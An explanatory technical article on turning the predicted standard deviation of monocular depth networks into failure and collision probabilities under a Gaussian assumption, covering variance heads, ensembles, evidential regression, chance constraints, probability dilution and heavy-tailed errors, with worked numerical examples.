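# Turning a Predicted Depth Uncertainty into a Probability of Failure: the Gaussian Assumption and Heavy-Tailed Errors

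## Predicted depth and where its standard deviation comes from

Monocular depth estimation means estimating the distance to the surface at each pixel of a single camera image. Neural networks learn to do this from images paired with measured distances, and robots, drones and driver-assistance systems can use the predictions to plan paths and avoid collisions. Many of these networks also output a standard deviation in metres for each pixel, which should indicate how wrong the predicted distance may be. Engineers and evaluators often turn the two numbers into a probability by assuming that the true distance follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, around the predicted distance. They then compute how likely it is that the prediction is badly wrong or that an obstacle is too close. We call this the Gaussian conversion. The result depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as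 its standard deviation, and a network can predict the standard deviation correctly even when the errors are far from Gaussian.

A standard deviation in metres makes sense only if the depth is in metres, and predicted depth is not always in metres. Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, distinguish ordinal depth (which surface is nearer), affine-invariant depth (correct up to an unknown scale and offset) and metric depth (absolute distances). Depth Anything V2, a large pretrained model from 2024, is strongest at affine-invariant depth, and developers usually fine-tune it on measured distances before using it for metric depth. Everything below concerns metric depth.

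### The basic quantities

If a pixel has a predicted depth μ of 10 m and a laser scanner measures its depth as 10.8 m, the residual (true depth minus predicted depth) is +0.8 m. If the predicted standard deviation σ is 0.5 m, dividing the residual by σ gives a standardised residual z of 1.6.

Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Residuals of −0.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 m have a mean of zero, a variance of 0.16 m² and a standard deviation of 0.4 m. The residuals of −0.6 and 0.6 m account for 90% of that variance because squaring gives large errors more weight.

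The Gaussian distribution has the density

p(y) = 1 / (σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y − μ)² / (2σ²)),

where y is the true depth. Once μ and σ are fixed, nothing else about the curve is free. For the pixel above it puts 68.3% of the probability between 9.5 and 10.5 m and 95.4% between 9 and 11 m. Such shares come from the error function, erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(−t²) dt. The share of a Gaussian within a distance a of its mean is erf(a / (σ√2)), so for a = 1 m and σ = 0.5 m it is erf(1.414) = 0.954, and 4.6% lies outside.

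A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tails fall off more slowly than a Gaussian's. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, is a mild example. With σ = 0.5 m, the probability of an error above 2 m is 0.35% under a Laplace distribution, about 55 times the 0.006% under a Gaussian with the same σ.

Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024) calls "statistical compatibility". If a system issues 1,000 intervals that should each contain the true depth with 95% probability, about 950 of them should contain it. The fraction that do is the coverage. If the coverage of these 95% intervals is only 80%, the system is overconfident.

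### The variance head

The most common source of σ is an extra output channel, the variance head, which the network learns together with the depth. Nix and Weigend introduced the idea for regression in general in 1994, in *Estimating the mean and variance of the target probability distribution*. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, brought it to per-pixel depth. The training loss for one pixel is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which up to a constant is

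L(μ, σ) = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

No dataset contains labels for σ, but the loss can train the network to predict it without them. Suppose the residual is 1 m. With σ = 0.5 m the loss is 1.31, with σ = 1 m it is 0.50, and with σ = 2 m it is 0.82. A small σ makes the first term large and a large σ makes the logarithm large, so the loss is lowest when σ matches the size of the error. The network cannot predict the residual of an individual pixel in advance, but it can learn how large residuals tend to be for pixels that look alike. Kendall and Gal had the network output log σ², which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero.

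When the network learns depth, the same loss gives less weight to errors at pixels with a large predicted σ. On the Make3D dataset, adding the variance output cut the mean relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error barely changed (3.92 to 3.93).

The head measures aleatoric uncertainty, the scatter in depth that remains among training pixels of similar appearance however much data the network is trained on. Kendall and Gal found it high on distant objects, reflective surfaces and the edges where one object hides another. It does not measure epistemic uncertainty, the part due to what the model has not learned. When Kendall and Gal took a network trained on Make3D and tested it on NYUv2, an indoor dataset not used in its training, the average learned variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461, while a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty rose from 2.78 to 4.87.

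### What the Gaussian loss recovers

The name of the loss suggests that it works only if the errors are Gaussian. That is wrong, and the reason matters for the Gaussian conversion. Fix an input image and a pixel, and let the true depth Y have conditional mean m and finite, non-zero conditional variance v, with any shape whatever. The average loss over Y is

E[L] = (v + (m − μ)²) / (2σ²) + ½ log σ².

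The prediction μ enters only through (m − μ)², so the best choice is μ = m for every σ. The derivative with respect to σ² is then −v/(2σ⁴) + 1/(2σ²), which is zero exactly when σ² = v. Minimising the Gaussian loss over all possible predictions therefore gives the true conditional mean m and variance v. The derivation does not use the shape of the distribution.

Statisticians call twice this loss the Dawid–Sebastiani score. Pic and colleagues list it as proper for distributions with finite variance, meaning that the true distribution attains the minimum expected score. It is not strictly proper, because any other distribution with the same mean and variance also attains that minimum. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) warns that scoring a Gaussian approximation by its log-likelihood in effect evaluates only the mean and variance.

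So a correct σ places a loose upper bound on the frequency of large errors but gives no other information about the tails. Suppose that for a certain kind of pixel the residual is ±0.2 m in 99 cases out of 100 and ±4 m in the remaining one, with either sign equally likely. The variance is 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 16 ≈ 0.20 m², and a perfectly trained network outputs the correct value, σ ≈ 0.45 m. A Gaussian with this σ puts the probability of an error larger than 3 m in either direction at about two in a hundred billion, but the real frequency is one in a hundred.

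The result also describes the minimum over all functions and over the distribution of the training data, whereas a real network has finite capacity and finite data. If its depth is off by (m − μ) on average, the best σ² grows to v + (m − μ)², so the head learns to include the network's squared bias in the variance it predicts. On new scenes the bias can be larger than any in training, and σ is then too small.

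### Heads that are not Gaussian

Kendall and Gal derived their method with the Gaussian loss and then ran their depth experiments with a Laplace one, because absolute errors usually worked better than squared errors in vision tasks. The practice continues. *VIMD* (2025), a system that combines a camera with inertial sensors, trains its depth output with

L = |y − μ| / b + log b,

where b is the width parameter of a Laplace distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution is √2 · b, so a head with b = 0.25 m corresponds to σ = 0.35 m, and anyone who feeds b itself into the error function understates σ by 29%. Labels can mislead as well. In *VIMD* the raw output carries the name log σ², but its exponential (plus a tiny constant) is b. Someone who took the name at face value would read b = 0.25 as a variance and get σ = 0.5 m.

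Multiplying b by √2 to get σ also assumes that the errors follow a Laplace distribution. Minimising the Laplace loss gives μ equal to the conditional median and b equal to the mean absolute deviation from it, whatever the shape of the errors, but the ratio of σ to b depends on that shape. If the errors are Gaussian, √2 · b overstates σ by 13%. For the pixels above with one gross error in a hundred, b is 0.238 m, so √2 · b is 0.34 m, while the true standard deviation is 0.45 m. The Gaussian loss recovers σ without an assumption about shape.

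A log-normal head needs a different conversion because its two outputs describe the logarithm of depth. Bergkvist, Rydell and colleagues (2026) tried one in *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* because depth cannot be negative. They used event cameras, which register brightness changes at each pixel instead of taking frames. If the logarithm of depth has a mean of 2.303 (the logarithm of 10) and a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected depth is 10.2 m and the standard deviation of depth is 2.06 m, with a longer tail on the far side.

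Networks that learn without measured distances often train by reconstructing one view of a scene from another, and their uncertainty output then describes the reconstruction error rather than the depth error. Marsal, Chabot and colleagues (2023) point out in *MonoProb* that even a perfect depth map can reconstruct an image badly if the brightness changes or a surface is shiny. Their method places a distribution on the depth inside the reconstruction, so the distribution's standard deviation describes uncertainty in depth.

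### Disagreement between predictions

Estimating epistemic uncertainty requires more than one prediction for the same pixel. An ensemble uses several separately trained networks to produce these predictions, while Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network and switches off a random selection of its units on each pass. In both cases, the variance of the predictions is the uncertainty estimate. If three networks predict 9.6, 10.0 and 10.4 m, the sample variance is 0.16 m² and the standard deviation is 0.4 m.

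That figure measures how much the networks disagree about the mean depth. It is zero when they all make the same mistake, and it leaves out the scatter that would remain even if they agreed. Kendall and Gal therefore add the average of the learned variances to the variance of the predicted depths. If each of the three networks also has a variance head that gives a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the total is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 m², or σ = 0.5 m. This is the variance of a mixture of Gaussians, which is generally not Gaussian. A mixture of Gaussians with the same mean but different widths has heavier tails than a single Gaussian with the same total variance.

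Ensembles use a lot of energy. Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026), in *UfM\**, measured 1,857 millijoules per image for the uncertainty of a ten-network ensemble on an embedded processor, compared with 10 for a variance head. Their alternative gets its extra predictions from images taken as the camera moves. A moving robot captures the same chair from several positions, and if the network's predicted positions for the chair do not match, at least one is wrong.

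The algorithm runs the network once per frame and groups the resulting 3D points into a few hundred ellipsoidal blobs, which are Gaussians that describe surfaces, not errors. It uses the known camera pose to move the blobs from earlier frames into the current view and pairs those that overlap in the image. For each pair, it computes a squared distance that combines the gap between the centres with the difference in shape, and it keeps a running average of these distances. The average is in square metres, and the method can add it to any variance the network already supplies. For example, an average of 0.09 m² added to a learned variance of 0.16 m² gives σ = 0.5 m.

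Adding the learned variance and the disagreement is a heuristic. Sudhakar and colleagues acknowledge that the two overlap, since a change in lighting can raise both. The method also assumes a static scene and cannot detect a prediction that is wrong in the same way from every position. Its advantage is that it needs no retraining. They applied it to the released Depth Anything V2, which has no uncertainty output, using the disagreement alone as the variance.

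### Evidential regression

*Deep Evidential Regression* (Amini, Schwarting and colleagues, 2019) estimates both kinds of uncertainty in one pass of a network. The network treats the depth as Gaussian with unknown mean and variance, and outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a distribution over those two unknowns. The predicted depth is γ, the expected data variance is β/(α − 1), and the variance of the mean is β/(ν(α − 1)). Averaging the Gaussian over this distribution gives a Student-t distribution for the true depth, with 2α degrees of freedom, centre γ and squared scale β(1 + ν)/(να). A Student-t resembles a Gaussian near the centre but has heavier tails, which get heavier as the degrees of freedom decrease.

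The variance of the Student-t distribution is exactly the sum of the two parts, and *Deep Evidential Regression for Sparse Forest Height Estimation from Multimodal Satellite Imagery* (2026) reports that sum as its total uncertainty. If a program passes on only this number, the heavy tail is lost, and a Gaussian conversion downstream replaces it with a thin one. For example, if α = 2, ν = 1 and β = 0.125 m², the Student-t has four degrees of freedom and each part of the variance is 0.125 m², so σ is 0.5 m. The probability of an error above 2 m is then 0.48%, or about one in 208, under the Student-t, but only about one in 16,000 under a Gaussian with the same σ.

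Sometimes only part of the variance is left out. Bergkvist and colleagues trained one of their networks on the Student-t likelihood but took its variance to be β/(κ(α − 1)), where κ is their symbol for ν. This is only the epistemic part. The full variance of the Student-t is larger by a factor of 1 + κ, so at κ = 10 their standard deviation is 3.3 times too small. This may do little harm when ranking pixels within an image, which is how they evaluated it, but it would seriously distort a failure probability.

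The four outputs depend not only on the data but also on how heavily the developer weights a penalty, |y − γ|(2ν + α), which Amini and colleagues add to discourage strong evidence where the prediction is wrong. They found that the network was overconfident when the weight was zero and that the uncertainty was inflated when the weight was too high.

### Decoding a confidence value

Another family of networks reconstructs 3D points from several images at once and outputs a per-pixel confidence C. DUSt3R introduced the loss these networks minimise, C·e − α log C, where e is the distance between the predicted and the true 3D point and α is a fixed constant (unrelated to the evidential α). *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (Deng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for pixels that share a confidence value, the loss is lowest when C equals α divided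 by their mean error, so α/C recovers that mean error. With α = 0.2 and C = 4, the mean error is 0.05.

That number differs from a σ for depth in three ways. It is a mean error rather than a standard deviation, and even for one-dimensional Gaussian errors the mean absolute error is only 0.80σ. It includes sideways displacement as well as depth error. It is also in training units, because the loss divides each scene by the mean distance of its points from the origin, so 0.05 means 0.4 m in a scene where that distance is 8 m. Deng and colleagues stress that the decoding holds only for the data, normalisation and reference measurements used in training, and outside them the decoded value is usually too small. At least one reconstruction system, MP-SfM, still converts such a confidence into the standard deviation of a depth estimate.

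### Current practice on Depth Anything V2

The widest recent comparison of these sources on one model is the journal version of Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2026), *A critical synthesis of uncertainty quantification and foundation models*. They fine-tuned Depth Anything V2 for metric depth at three model sizes and on four datasets: NYUv2 (rooms), Cityscapes (streets), UseGeo (aerial images) and HOPE (household objects, with synthetic training images and real test images). They compared five methods: a variance head with the Gaussian loss, dropout with ten passes, a sub-ensemble of ten output heads on one shared encoder, a learned confidence, and test-time augmentation, which flips the image and takes the variance of the predictions. They ruled out full ensembles because each member would have to start from random weights and so lose the pretraining.

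Their main threshold-free measure is the area under the sparsification error curve. To compute it, they remove pixels in order of decreasing uncertainty, track the error of the remaining pixels, and compare the resulting curve with the one obtained by removing the pixels with the largest errors first. An area of zero would mean that the uncertainty ranks the pixels perfectly by error. The results for the smallest model follow.

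| Source of uncertainty | Time per image, NYUv2 (ms) | NYUv2 | Cityscapes | UseGeo | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 12.9 | 0.068 | 2.188 | 3.167 | 0.136 |
| Learned confidence | 12.9 | 0.170 | 5.999 | 3.085 | 0.424 |
| Dropout | 128.4 | 0.082 | 3.644 | 2.978 | 0.185 |
| Sub-ensemble | 36.5 | 0.091 | 2.855 | 3.383 | 0.235 |
| Test-time augmentation | 40.0 | 0.091 | 4.410 | 2.889 | 0.200 |

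Landgraf and colleagues recommend the variance head, which ranks the errors best on three of the four datasets and adds no measurable time. Its lead is less complete than they suggest in their summary, because on Cityscapes the sub-ensemble is slightly ahead at both larger model sizes. The sub-ensemble's rank correlation with the actual error is also clearly higher there (0.73 against 0.61 for the middle size).

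On the aerial images, the variance head marks as uncertain only 24 to 29% of the pixels whose depth is off by more than 25%, whereas dropout marks about two thirds. Landgraf and colleagues attribute this to the large distances, which inflate the loss. But changing the units only adds a constant to the Gaussian loss and doesn't move its minimum, so the problem is probably in the optimisation. Rescaling the depths before training, as they suggest, may fix it. None of the five methods ranked the errors well on this dataset.

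All the uncertainty scores in the study depend only on how the pixels within an image rank by σ. The threshold between "certain" and "uncertain" is the median σ of each image, so doubling every σ would not change any score. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a variance head finds the doubtful pixels, but it does not test whether σ has the right size in metres. Landgraf and colleagues consider standard calibration measures hard to apply because depth errors are continuous, with no natural line between right and wrong. Sudhakar and colleagues set the line at an error of 25% of the predicted depth. They treat each prediction as a Gaussian and compare the probability it gives to errors within that limit with the fraction of pixels whose errors are within it.

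## Defining the failure and computing its probability

An engineer needs an exact definition of failure before computing its probability, and two definitions are common. To judge how far to trust the depth map, the engineer can set a relative-error limit, so that a prediction fails if the true depth differs from it by more than a fraction δ of the predicted value. To judge whether the robot will hit something, the engineer can set a safe distance s and count any true depth below s as a failure, whatever the network predicted.

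### The two formulas

Both probabilities follow from the share of a Gaussian that lies between two limits. If the true depth Y is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the standardised residual z is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the probability that z is below t is ½[1 + erf(t/√2)]. Subtracting the value at a lower limit a from the value at an upper limit b gives

P(a < Y < b) = ½[erf((b − μ)/(√2σ)) − erf((a − μ)/(√2σ))].

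Under the relative-error definition, the prediction is acceptable if Y lies between (1 − δ)μ and (1 + δ)μ. Both limits are δμ from the mean, so the share between them is erf(δμ/(√2σ)), and the probability of failure is what remains:

P(|Y − μ| > δμ) = 1 − erf(δμ/(√2σ)).

The probability of failure here depends only on the ratio σ/μ, so a pixel at 4 m with σ = 0.4 m has the same probability of failure as one at 40 m with σ = 4 m.

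For the safe distance, the upper limit is s and the lower limit is minus infinity, where the error function equals −1. Therefore

P(Y < s) = ½[1 + erf((s − μ)/(√2σ))].

This depends on how many standard deviations separate the prediction from s.

For a pixel with μ = 4 m and σ = 0.4 m, an error above 1 m (25% of the prediction) exceeds 2.5 standard deviations and has probability 1 − erf(1.768) = 1.2%. A true depth below 2 m is more than five standard deviations below the prediction and has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about one in 3.5 million. If σ were 0.6 m, the probability of an error above 1 m would rise about 8-fold to 9.6%, but the probability of a depth below 2 m would rise 1,500-fold to 0.043%.

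Very small probabilities can be lost to rounding in code. At ten standard deviations the true value is 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴, but a program that evaluates ½[1 + erf(…)] in double precision returns exactly zero because the error function rounds to −1. The equivalent formula ½ erfc((μ − s)/(√2σ)) avoids this problem by using the complementary error function, erfc(x) = 1 − erf(x), without performing the subtraction.

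### Three meanings of "within 25%"

The 25% limit in the 2026 paper by Sudhakar and colleagues comes from an earlier version of their method. In *Uncertainty from Motion for DNN Monocular Depth Estimation*, Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022) define a pixel's confidence as the share of the Gaussian within that limit, which equals erf(0.25μ/(√2σ)). The probability of failure is one minus the confidence. For the pixel at 4 m, the confidence is 98.8%.

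"Within 25%" can also mean that the prediction lies within 25% of the true depth. Then |μ − Y| must be below 0.25Y, which holds when Y is between μ/1.25 and μ/0.75. Many depth benchmarks use a third rule, under which the larger of the two depths divided by the smaller must be below 1.25. The accepted range is then μ/1.25 to 1.25μ. The Gaussian gives a different answer in each case:

| Rule for an acceptable prediction | Accepted true depths if μ = 4 m | Failure if σ = 0.4 m | Failure if σ = 1 m |
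|---|---|---|---|
| Truth within 25% of the prediction | 3 to 5 m | 1.2% | 31.7% |
| Prediction within 25% of the truth | 3.2 to 5.33 m | 2.3% | 30.3% |
| Ratio of the two below 1.25 | 3.2 to 5 m | 2.9% | 37.1% |

The ratio rule is always the strictest, because it accepts only the depths that both other rules accept. Which of the other two is stricter depends on σ. When σ is small, the rule that accepts depths from 3.2 m to 5.33 m is stricter, because almost all failures fall beyond the nearest limit, and 3.2 m is nearer to the prediction than 3 m. When σ exceeds about 18% of μ, that rule becomes the less strict of the two, because its higher upper limit outweighs its closer lower limit.

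The choice of rule also affects measured accuracy. Sudhakar and colleagues report results under two of the rules for the same networks on the NYUv2 validation images. For one network, 81.0% of predictions are within 25% of the truth, but only 77.0% pass the ratio rule. The 2022 paper prefers the error relative to the truth, arguing that the ratio rule does not measure relative error when the true depth is larger than the prediction. In that case the rule divides the error by the prediction.

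The 2022 paper defines confidence by an interval around the prediction but accuracy by an interval around the truth, so comparing the two can make even a perfect forecast look miscalibrated. At σ/μ = 0.1, a network whose errors were exactly Gaussian would have a confidence of 98.8% and an accuracy of 97.7%, making it look slightly overconfident. At σ/μ = 0.25, it would look slightly underconfident. The 2026 paper avoids this problem in its calibration error by measuring accuracy on the same interval as confidence, but its separate accuracy figures are still relative to the truth.

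An interval around the prediction also has a drawback. Sudhakar and colleagues point out that the interval changes with the prediction, so confidences from different networks are not directly comparable. Suppose two networks estimate the distance to the same wall and both output σ = 0.4 m, but one predicts 4 m and the other 5 m. The computed probability of failure is 1.2% for the 4 m prediction and 0.18% for the 5 m prediction, because 25% of 5 m is a wider margin. The network that predicts 5 m gets the higher confidence even if the wall is at 4 m.

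The relative-error definition also counts errors in both directions. In the example, half of the 1.2% comes from true depths above 5 m, where the wall is farther away than predicted. Those errors may slow down a robot that only needs to avoid the wall, but they do not cause a collision.

### Safe distances and chance constraints

Motion planners often use the safe-distance formula in reverse. They fix the largest probability of collision they will accept, ε, and solve for the distance the robot must keep. Control engineers call such a requirement a chance constraint. Zhu and Alonso-Mora (2019), in *Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance for MAVs in Dynamic Environments*, use it to steer small drones (micro aerial vehicles, or MAVs) around each other and around walking people. They start from a standard result for a position x that is Gaussian with mean x̂ and covariance matrix Σ:

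Pr(aᵀx ≤ b) = ½ + ½ erf((b − aᵀx̂)/√(2aᵀΣa)).

Here a is a direction in space and b is a limit along it. For depth along the camera's line of sight, aᵀx̂ is μ, aᵀΣa is σ² and b is s, which gives the formula above. Requiring the probability to be at most ε, for any ε below 0.5, is then the same as requiring

μ − s ≥ √2 σ · erf⁻¹(1 − 2ε).

The condition no longer contains the uncertain quantity, so the planner only has to keep a margin that is a fixed multiple of σ. Zhu and Alonso-Mora set ε to 0.03, which gives a margin of 1.88σ. With σ = 0.4 m and a safe distance of 2 m, the planner would accept any predicted depth of at least 2.75 m. If ε were one in a million, the margin would be 4.75σ and the limit 3.90 m. The margin grows only 2.5 times for a threshold 30,000 times stricter, and only because the tail of a Gaussian falls off so fast.

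The probability of an error beyond a given multiple of σ depends on the number of dimensions and on whether errors in both directions count. Zhu and Alonso-Mora note that a probability of 0.03 corresponds to a 3σ ellipsoid, and a three-dimensional Gaussian has 2.9% of its mass outside that ellipsoid. In one dimension, only 0.27% lies outside ±3σ, and half of that is on the near side.

The formula is exact for a single depth, but a collision between two drones needs an approximation. They collide if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii, so the collision probability is the mass of a three-dimensional Gaussian inside a sphere, which has no closed form. Zhu and Alonso-Mora replace the sphere with the half-space behind a plane that touches it on the side facing the mean. The half-space contains the sphere, so its probability is an upper bound, and the error function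 gives it directly. For an ellipsoidal obstacle, they first rescale space to turn the ellipsoid into a sphere. In their test case, numerical integration gives a collision probability of 0.011 and the half-space formula gives about 0.017. Both are below the limit of 0.03, so the planner may accept the position. An older method, which enlarges the obstacle by the size of the uncertainty, would have rejected it.

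Zhu and Alonso-Mora also flew two drones that had to swap places, with 50 runs at each of three noise levels. A planner that ignored uncertainty succeeded in 64% of runs at the middle level and 36% at the highest, while the chance-constrained planner succeeded in every run. This is good evidence that the margin helps, but it does not test the Gaussian assumption, because they created the noise by adding Gaussian errors to accurate position measurements. In their simulation of six drones, when each drone wrongly assumed that the others would keep a constant velocity, the smallest separation fell to 0.56 m, below the 0.6 m at which the drones touch. They concluded that a 97% confidence level was not enough for the constant-velocity model.

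Lin, Zhu and Alonso-Mora (2020), in *Robust Vision-based Obstacle Avoidance for Micro Aerial Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, apply the same constraint to obstacles that a drone detects with its own stereo camera. They add the covariance of the drone's own position to an empirically determined covariance for the obstacle's detected position, because σ for depth is only part of the uncertainty in the distance between the two. If the depth has σ = 0.4 m and the drone's position along the same line has an independent σ of 0.3 m, the total σ is 0.5 m. For an obstacle estimated to be 4 m away, the probability that it is within 2 m then rises from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 110.

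In *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) apply the same mathematics to driving. They define the probability of collision as the integral of the other vehicle's position and heading density over all configurations in which the two vehicles overlap. Most of that integral needs numerical methods, but the error function gives the parts for the other car's speed and heading. They chose Gaussians because other work on motion planning often does. They define risk as the expected severity of a collision, with severity based on kinetic energy. Risk peaks at 3.3 × 10⁵ in their simulated head-on crash, so it cannot be read as a probability of crashing.

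### From one pixel to a whole journey

Both formulas apply to one pixel at one instant, but an engineer usually wants the probability of a failure anywhere in the image or at any time during a manoeuvre. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels. If each had a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ of being nearer than 2 m, the probability that at least one is nearer could be as high as the sum, 1.4%. This probability is lower if neighbouring pixels tend to be wrong together, as they would when a network misjudges a whole object.

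The same problem arises over time. Zhu and Alonso-Mora plan 20 steps of 0.05 seconds and limit the collision probability with each obstacle to 0.03 at every step. Adding these limits gives a bound of 60% for one second of flight. The probability could reach 46% if the steps were independent, and would be at most 3% if they all failed together. They consider the sum far too conservative and apply the limit to each step separately, arguing that the planner replans many times a second. The 0.03 threshold therefore does not limit the probability of a collision over a whole flight.

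Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, try to estimate the total probability directly for overtaking in car racing, where a planner that relies on the summed bound would rarely overtake. They compute the collision probability P(t) at several instants, convert each to a rate λ(t) = P(t)/(1 − P(t)), and take 1 − exp(−∫λ dt) as the probability for the whole manoeuvre. In 446 simulated overtaking scenarios, the average error was 77% smaller than that of five earlier methods. However, P/(1 − P) has no units, so the integral depends on the unit of time. If P stays at 0.03 for one second, the total is 3% with time in seconds and practically 100% with time in milliseconds. The accuracy in the racing simulations is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at other speeds and time scales.

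### Negative depths and other scales

A Gaussian has no lower bound, so it always assigns some probability to negative depths, which would put the surface behind the camera. This probability is negligible for μ = 4 m and σ = 0.4 m, but it grows with σ/μ, reaching 2.3% when σ is half the predicted depth and 15.9% when the two are equal. If μ and σ are both 4 m, the safe-distance formula gives a 30.9% probability that the true depth is below 2 m, and more than half of that comes from depths below zero.

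One remedy is to apply the Gaussian to a transformed depth, such as the logarithm of depth that a log-normal head uses. Some networks and most stereo systems work with inverse depth, 1/Y. A stereo camera measures disparity, the shift of a point between its two images, which is proportional to inverse depth. A fixed disparity error causes a larger depth error at greater distances, and Lin and colleagues note that the depth error generally grows with the square of the depth.

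The choice of scale has an enormous effect on small probabilities. Suppose that three systems all report a depth of 4 m with an uncertainty equivalent to 0.4 m, but that the Gaussian describes depth in one, log depth in another and inverse depth in the third. For small errors, the standard deviation of log depth is σ/μ = 0.1 and that of inverse depth is σ/μ² = 0.025 per metre. The same two failures then have these probabilities:

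| Quantity assumed Gaussian | Standard deviation | Error above 1 m | True depth below 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.4 m | 1.2% | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Log depth | 0.1 | 1.5% | 2.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| Inverse depth | 0.025 per metre | 2.3% | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |

The probability of an error above 1 m only about doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the probability of a depth below 2 m falls by more than 16 orders of magnitude. Going from 4 m to 2 m raises the inverse depth from 0.25 to 0.5 per metre, or ten standard deviations, but going from 4 m to 8 m lowers it by only five. Under a Gaussian in inverse depth, most large errors are therefore at depths greater than 4 m. All three curves are similar within one standard deviation of 4 m, so an engineer cannot choose between them from typical errors.

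It is best to compute the probability on the scale that the network's output describes. For a log-normal head with mean m and standard deviation τ of log depth, the probability of a depth below s is ½[1 + erf((ln s − m)/(√2τ))]. Converting τ to metres first and then using the depth formula would change the answer by a factor of more than 100,000 in this example. The ratio rule is also simpler on the log scale. If m is the logarithm of the predicted depth, the probability that the ratio exceeds 1.25 is 1 − erf(ln 1.25/(√2τ)), which is 2.6% for τ = 0.1.

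### When a larger σ lowers the computed danger

A larger σ raises the computed probability of failure when the predicted depth μ is above the safe distance s, but lowers it when μ is below s. With s = 2 m and μ = 1.5 m, the probability that the true depth is below 2 m is almost 100% for σ = 0.1 m, 84% for σ = 0.5 m and 60% for σ = 2 m. In this case, a network that predicts a larger σ because the image is blurred makes the obstacle look less dangerous.

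The effect is limited for this event because the probability stays above 50% whenever the prediction is below s, however large σ becomes. A robot with a braking threshold below 50% will therefore still brake. This is also why the chance constraint needs ε below 0.5, which makes the margin positive, so that no value of σ can make a prediction inside the safe distance acceptable. The effect does harm a system that ranks obstacles by their computed probability, or one that reacts only above a high threshold, for example 90%.

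Satellite operators face a version of the problem, called probability dilution, that has no such limit. When tracking data suggest that two objects will pass close to each other, analysts compute the probability that the distance between them will be smaller than their combined radius. For a combined radius of 10 m and an estimated miss distance of 50 m, the probability of collision is below one in 10¹⁵ if the position has a standard deviation of 5 m in each direction of the plane in which the objects would meet. The probability peaks at 1.5% when the standard deviation is 35 m, then falls to 0.02% at 500 m and below one in 10,000 at 800 m. *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events*, by Hejduk, Snow and Newman, gives one in 10,000 as the usual threshold for moving a satellite, so an operator with tracking data this poor would do nothing.

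In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) attribute dilution to the bounded set of positions that count as a collision. As σ grows, the Gaussian spreads over a larger area and less of its probability falls within that fixed set. Replacing the Gaussian does not help, because the shape of the distribution is not the cause. By contrast, the condition "true depth below s" covers everything on one side of s, so its probability under a Gaussian centred on either side approaches 50% as σ grows.

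Researchers disagree about whether operators should act on a diluted probability. Hejduk and colleagues compare the situation to knowing only that two cars are somewhere in a large car park. The cars are probably not next to each other, but nobody has shown that they are far apart. Hejduk and colleagues still recommend treating diluted probabilities like any others. Manoeuvres have risks of their own, such as a stuck thruster or lost scientific data, so they think an operator should need positive evidence of danger before making one. Balch and colleagues argue that the probability is misleading because the satellites' paths are fixed and only the estimates vary. They would move the satellite whenever the two objects' uncertainty ellipsoids overlap, a rule that becomes more cautious as σ grows. Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) propose another frequentist method in a reply, *Confidence in confidence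 distributions!*

The case for ignoring dilution is weaker for a robot, since slowing down or taking another image is usually much easier than moving a satellite. Balch and colleagues' distinction between real variation and ignorance also applies to depth. If σ comes from a well-trained variance head, a low probability can be a real frequency, meaning that few of the pixels that look like this one have a surface in the danger zone. A low probability may reflect only ignorance of where the surface is if σ comes from disagreement between networks.

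Dilution can occur in depth-based planning wherever the danger zone has a far edge. Suppose a drone plans to hover 6 m ahead and would hit a thin cable if the cable's true depth were between 5.7 and 6.3 m. The predicted depth is 5 m. With σ = 1 m the collision probability is 14.5%, but with σ = 10 m it is 2.4%, and a planner with a 3% threshold would accept the position. The half-space bound of Zhu and Alonso-Mora prevents this by counting every depth beyond 5.7 m as a collision, which gives 47% for σ = 10 m.

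Cutting off the negative depths can introduce the same fault. If an engineer removes the part of the Gaussian below zero and rescales the rest, the danger zone becomes the interval from 0 to s. With μ = 1.5 m and s = 2 m, the probability of being too close is 48% for σ = 2 m but only 14% for σ = 10 m. The original formula never goes below 50% for these values of μ and s. A σ of 10 m would be unusual for a surface predicted at 1.5 m, so the fault will rarely decide whether a robot brakes. For a collision check, the impossible negative depths do no harm if the program counts them as "too close".

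## What the Gaussian assumes and how heavy tails change the answer

The formulas for both failure events are exact if the true depth really is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. That condition combines four assumptions, and a network can violate any one of them while meeting the other three:

- The network has no bias, so the residuals of pixels that look alike average zero.
- The predicted standard deviation has the right size for each measurement, and not merely on average over many.
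- The residuals have a single peak and are symmetric around it, so a surface is as likely to be 1 m nearer than predicted as 1 m farther away.
- The standardised residuals have Gaussian tails, so large values are as rare as the error function implies.

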